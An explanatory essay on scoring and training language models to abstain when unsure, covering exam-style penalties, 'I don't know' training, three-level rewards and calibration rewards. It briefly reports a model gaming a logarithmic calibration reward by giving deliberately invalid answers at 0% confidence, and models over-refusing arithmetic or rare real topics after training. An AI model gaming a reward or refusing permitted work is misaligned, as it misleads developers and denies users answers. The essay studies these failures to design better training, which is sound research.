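Suppose a language model is asked 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 easy ones and a 30% chance on each of 40 hard ones. If it answers everything, it will get 54 + 12 = 66 right and 34 wrong on average. If it abstains on the hard questions, it will average 54 right and 6 wrong.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score under binary grading | Score with a penalty of 3 |
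|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | 66 | −36 |
| Abstain on the hard questions | 54 | 6 | 54 | 36 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that guesses scores higher under binary grading, but deducting three points per error puts the model that abstains ahead. However, a model can abstain on just the hard questions only if it can tell which ones they are. If it can't, it will have the same 66% confidence in every answer. With this penalty, answering raises its expected score only when its confidence is above 75%, so its best policy is to abstain on everything and score 0. For every 100 questions, this removes 34 false answers but also 66 correct ones.

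Most models are somewhere in between. If a model correctly classifies 80% of the questions in each group as easy or hard, it will answer 48 easy questions and 8 hard ones. On average, it will get about 46 right and 10 wrong, for a score of about 14. A penalty alone therefore cannot replace monitoring.

Cacioli found that, among four small models, those whose confidence best distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones also gained the most accuracy from withholding their least confident answers. The two rankings matched exactly. Accuracy did not predict the gain. Gemma 2 9B answered the most trivia questions correctly but had the least informative confidence. Two rankings of four models would match exactly by chance only one time in 24, though some agreement was likely because both measures use the same confidence data.

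### Stating how sure the model should be

Examiners can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers and telling students about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in the tests that companies use to compare models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, along with the scoring rule. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points.

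The September 2025 version of their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the correct value under the formula is 0.75/0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 67%, so a model that is 70% sure would lose points on average by following the instruction to abstain. The version in *Nature* has the correct figure.

Some tests of models already penalize wrong answers, but few state the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues argue that without a stated penalty, no single model can be best for everyone, because the right amount of caution depends on the model's purpose. With a stated penalty, one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers. They also want the penalties added to tests that companies already care about, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because companies can easily ignore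 a separate test of hallucination.

The *Nature* paper tests whether this would change what companies have reason to build. It uses the safeguard that discards an answer if a second attempt contradicts it. The table shows the average score per question without and with the safeguard.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, told to guess | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
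|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers scores only when there is no penalty for errors and the model hasn't been told to guess. With a penalty of 1, it helps every model, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. Grading errors more harshly would therefore be enough to give companies a reason to adopt it. Stating the scoring rule also removes the conflict with accuracy, because a model told that errors carry no penalty can guess on that test and be careful elsewhere. But the small gains in the second column come from a different procedure. When the question told the model never to abstain, the safeguard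 picked the better of the two answers instead of discarding them.

Several studies found that models respond weakly or erratically to stated confidence targets, so stating a target won't make today's models abstain correctly. Developers can use the targets to grade models, and could also train on them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged replies such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than either an unhedged answer or no answer.

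### Practice at saying "I don't know"

Children made fewer errors and gave just as many right answers when they practised on both answerable and unanswerable questions. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives models similar practice. The trainer identifies which questions a model can't answer, then trains the model to reply "I don't know" to those and to give the correct answer to the rest.

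In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a version of this one. They had the model answer each training question 256 times and labelled a question as unknown only if every answer was wrong. Under this very generous definition of knowledge, a model that is right once in 256 attempts is trained to answer, although it will nearly always be wrong unless it also learns the fact.

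Their own method uses rewards instead of labels. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, as on an exam with a penalty of 1. They compared it with a reward that treats abstentions as errors. The table averages the results over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
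|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Abstention counts as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Abstention scores zero | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | | |
| No further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| "I don't know" labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
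| Abstention counts as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Abstention scores zero | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

Llama abstained about as often after training with the labels as with the three-level reward, but only the reward made its remaining answers more reliable, raising the share that were right from 38% to 60%. With the labels, that share did not improve, so Llama had become more cautious without getting better at choosing which questions to answer. Qwen did get somewhat better at this with the labels, but it lost more than half of its right answers.

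### Why a zero for abstaining works

Much of the difference comes from the training method, which compares several attempts at the same question and makes those that score above their average more likely and the rest less likely. If one attempt abstains and scores 0 while another is wrong and scores −1, the average is −0.5. The abstention is above it, so training makes the model more likely to abstain on such questions.

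When some attempts are right, the effect depends on how many. Suppose a model tries a question eight times and gets two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention. The average reward is (2 − 5)/8 = −3/8, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better than average and training encourages it. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +3/8, and training discourages abstention. The reward therefore encourages abstention when the model is wrong more often than right, which is the 50% threshold that a penalty of 1 should produce. Developers don't have to determine in advance what the model knows, because the average reward is calculated from its own attempts.

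Wei and colleagues also tried labelling unknown questions in advance and giving full marks for abstaining on them. Adding this to the three-level reward did not improve results, and they suggest this was because the labels went out of date as the model learned.

The three-level reward did reduce the share of questions Llama answered correctly, from 36.7% when abstentions counted as errors to 31.0%. But when abstentions counted as errors, Llama also gave many more wrong answers, so only about 12% of its additional answers were right. By comparison, more than half of the answers that students withheld on two-option questions were right, though a blind guess is much more likely to be correct on those questions.

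The gap in correct answers between the two rewards was larger when Llama had documents to read. It got 44.4% of the questions right with the three-level reward and 52.2% when abstentions counted as errors. Both figures were higher than the 37.7% it got right before training, and the three-level reward cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%.

These models were small and answered short questions, and another language model marked their answers. The results were similar with three different markers, but any marker that accepts plausible errors weakens the penalty. If it accepted a tenth of wrong answers, the threshold for answering would fall from 50% to 44%. If it accepted half, a wrong answer would score zero on average and the model would have no reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that automatic markers sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

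### Rewards for accurate confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model could always answer and state how sure it is. People who get feedback on such statements become better calibrated, and Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned this feedback into a reward. If s is the model's stated confidence, written as a proportion, the reward is

right answer: 1 − (1 − s)²

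wrong answer: −s²

The squared terms penalise the distance between the stated confidence and what happened. To see why honesty pays, let q be the answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is

q[1 − (1 − s)²] − (1 − q)s² = 2qs − s² = q² − (s − q)²

The last term is zero when s equals q and reduces the reward otherwise. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The first term, q², grows with the chance of being right, so the model also gains by giving its best answer.

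This reward is also higher for a model that can tell easy questions from hard ones. In the example with 100 questions, a model that gives 66% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated and has an expected total reward of 43.6. A model that correctly gives 90% for the easy questions and 30% for the hard ones has an expected total of 52.2. Training can use this difference in reward only if something inside the model separates the easy questions from the hard ones.

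Other formulas that reward honest probabilities can favor deliberately wrong answers when combined with a reward for correctness. A logarithmic penalty, for example, has no upper limit. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right would gain 0.30 on average for correctness but lose 0.61 to the penalty. It would score better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which incurs no penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of training methods, notes that the squared penalty prevents this because it can never exceed 1.

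Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task in which one of the answers was always invalid. With the logarithmic penalty, the model almost always chose the invalid answer and gave it 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy. With the squared penalty, it made real predictions, got 34.4% right and stayed well calibrated.

Damani and colleagues report that, across a range of question sets, the squared reward substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions not used in training. Ordinary rewards for correct answers made calibration worse.

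A model trained in this way still doesn't abstain. If "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it earns 0, while an honest guess earns q², which is never less. Certainty-based marking in exams has the same property. Someone else can choose how confident the model must be for an answer to be shown, so a pharmacy's software might hide every answer below 95% and a quiz app might show them all. Stated confidence only protects people if the software or the reader acts on it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it always states 0% confidence.

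The squared reward is closely related to stated confidence targets. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, with t drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each question. A model that answers whenever its confidence s is above t will on average earn

right answer: s + (1 − s²)/2

wrong answer: (1 − s²)/2

These are half of the squared rewards plus a constant of ½, so the incentives are identical. Under the squared reward the model only has to state a number, but in the test it must also act on that number, which models have often failed to do. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim to train both skills, using rewards that likewise favor honesty to encourage models to abstain or flag their doubts when confidence is low.

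### Moving the criterion and the sensitivity separately

If training makes a model abstain more, the model may have become more cautious, better at judging, or both. Dong and colleagues built a test that separates the two. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. A rule calculates the right answer from the state of the room and what the tool does, so nobody has to judge it. They measure sensitivity by how steeply the model's rate of "Yes" answers rises as the tool becomes more helpful, and the criterion by how helpful the tool must be before the model says "Yes" half the time.

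They changed the models in two ways. First, they found a pattern in each model's activations associated with answering "Yes" and added it while the model ran. They then trained an unaltered copy to give the same answers as the altered model, a method called distillation. Separately, they trained the models on the correct answers. The table shows the results on questions about new situations and tools. A positive criterion means caution about acting.

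| Model | Sensitivity: before / after distillation / after correct answers | Criterion: before / after distillation / after correct answers | Accuracy: before / after distillation / after correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | +2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 | 60% / 64% / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | +1.88 / +0.86 / +0.18 | 65% / 70% / 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | +2.17 / +0.30 / −0.41 | 59% / 61% / 83% |
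| Mistral 24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | +3.47 / +0.19 / +0.08 | 59% / 62% / 79% |

Distillation made all four models more likely to act without significantly changing their sensitivity, though the data could not rule out a meaningful change for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Training on correct answers raised every model's sensitivity and moved the criterion close to zero. The shift in criterion affected accuracy much more than the gain in sensitivity did.

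Dong and colleagues then gave the models six other tests, such as deciding whether to call a software tool or whether a problem contains enough information to solve. The distilled models were more likely to act on all six. This helped models that had been too cautious and usually hurt those that had been too bold. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to these tests, where training on correct answers had mixed effects, similar to those of training on shuffled answers.

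Distillation probably worked in part by training the models to favour the word "Yes". To check this, the researchers trained two models directly to favour "Yes" and compared them with the distilled models on two tests whose answers were not yes or no. The distilled models moved further towards acting, but for Qwen3-8B the preference for "Yes" accounted for at least half of the shift.

These results apply only indirectly to factual questions. The prompt describes the state of the room, so the model has to read and reason, whereas answering a question about someone's birthday requires judging one's own memory. The distillation also made models readier to respond, but reducing confabulation requires more caution. The study does show that training can change a model's readiness to respond without improving its judgement, and that the change can spread to other tasks.

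### How much abstention is too much?

How often a model should abstain depends on how bad an error is. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for abstaining is a, and q is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has the higher expected reward when q − (1 − q) is greater than a, or when q is above (1 + a)/2. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it had documents to read.

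| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The researchers conclude that a positive reward for abstaining causes excessive abstention, because they score models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. By that measure, the model with a reward of 0 scores 37.2 and the model with a reward of 0.5 scores 34.7. But if each abstention is worth half a point, the model with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 63% of the extra withheld answers were right. We would expect this from a model that had raised the confidence it needs to answer from 50% to 75%.

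Other abstentions are mistakes regardless of the stakes. Wei and colleagues trained a model on factual questions and then tested it on school-level arithmetic problems. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After training with "I don't know" labels, it abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%.

Excessive caution may not be the whole explanation. The same model solved only 16.3% after ordinary training on correct answers, even though it never abstained. Both methods taught it to give short answers without written working, so it may have lost much of its ability to do arithmetic. In that case, many of its abstentions were justified. Training with the three-level reward avoided both problems, producing a model that solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

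### Rare real things as well as foils

Foils are useful for training because they are easy to make and the right response to them is always clear. But if the training contains only foils and famous things, a model can get everything right by refusing whatever looks unusual, and it would then refuse to discuss a small town it knows well. The tests with invented phrases suggest that this is a real risk, because models that abstained more on foils also tended to abstain more on rare real concepts.

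Training, like testing, therefore needs foils and also obscure real things, including some that the model knows. Those are especially useful because they can show when the model wrongly refuses to answer, which foils can't. Which obscure things a model knows varies between models and changes during training, so a fixed list will gradually go out of date.

Foils and unknown facts may also need different replies. If a user asks for the capital of Norlandia, the most helpful answer is that there seems to be no such country, but if the user asks for an obscure researcher's birthday, the model should say that it doesn't know. A reward that treats every abstention alike doesn't train a model to distinguish these cases. Similarly, children told to say "I don't know" became less likely to correct a false detail.

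### Does the training carry over?

The evidence on factual questions is encouraging. Wei and colleagues trained their models on one set of questions, and the models also improved on the other three sets. On HotpotQA, for example, which requires combining facts from several sources, when Llama answered without documents, its wrong answers fell from 53.9% to 18.9%, while its right answers fell only from 34.0% to 33.2%. Damani and colleagues also found better calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question. But all of these tests have short answers that a marker can check, so they don't show whether a model would leave a doubtful date out of a long biography, or stop to ask before an automated task goes wrong.

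Training a model too closely on one situation may teach it very little about others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic in which training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved a model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which looked quite different from the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The study was about ethical conduct, so it doesn't show how to teach abstention, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model that abstains perfectly on the kind of foils it was trained on will also abstain correctly elsewhere.

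The three-level reward carried over, while the gain in sensitivity in the tool test did not, possibly because the reward depends on the model's own errors. A model can earn the reward by acting on a general sign of doubt that also exists for other questions, whereas the correct answers about tools may mostly have taught the model about tools. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models and tasks. Researchers could test it by measuring the internal signs of doubt before and after training, on questions unlike the training questions.

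### Where the comparison with people gives no guidance

A model can answer the same question 256 times without remembering its earlier answers, so a developer can measure how often it is right or discard answers that change. People usually remember their first answer when they hear a question again, so research on people provides little evidence about how far repetition can replace a sense of doubt. Repetition can't help with mistakes that a model makes every time.

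Psychologists also have nothing like distillation from an altered copy. They can change a person's willingness to answer only through instructions, rewards or experience, all of which may also change how carefully the person thinks. Nor do studies of people prepare us for the model that gave deliberately invalid answers with 0% confidence. Volunteers in a calibration study could do the same, but most would want to get some questions right.

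The hardest choice is how cautious a model should be when nobody has stated a penalty. A student taking an exam can read the rules, but the same model may answer both a pub quiz question and a nurse's question about a dose. OpenAI's guidelines rank a wrong answer below no answer, but this ranking is consistent with a penalty of 0.1 or 9, for which the confidence thresholds for answering are 9% and 90%. Research on exams can help predict how a penalty will affect guessing, but it doesn't measure how much worse a wrong dose is than no dose.
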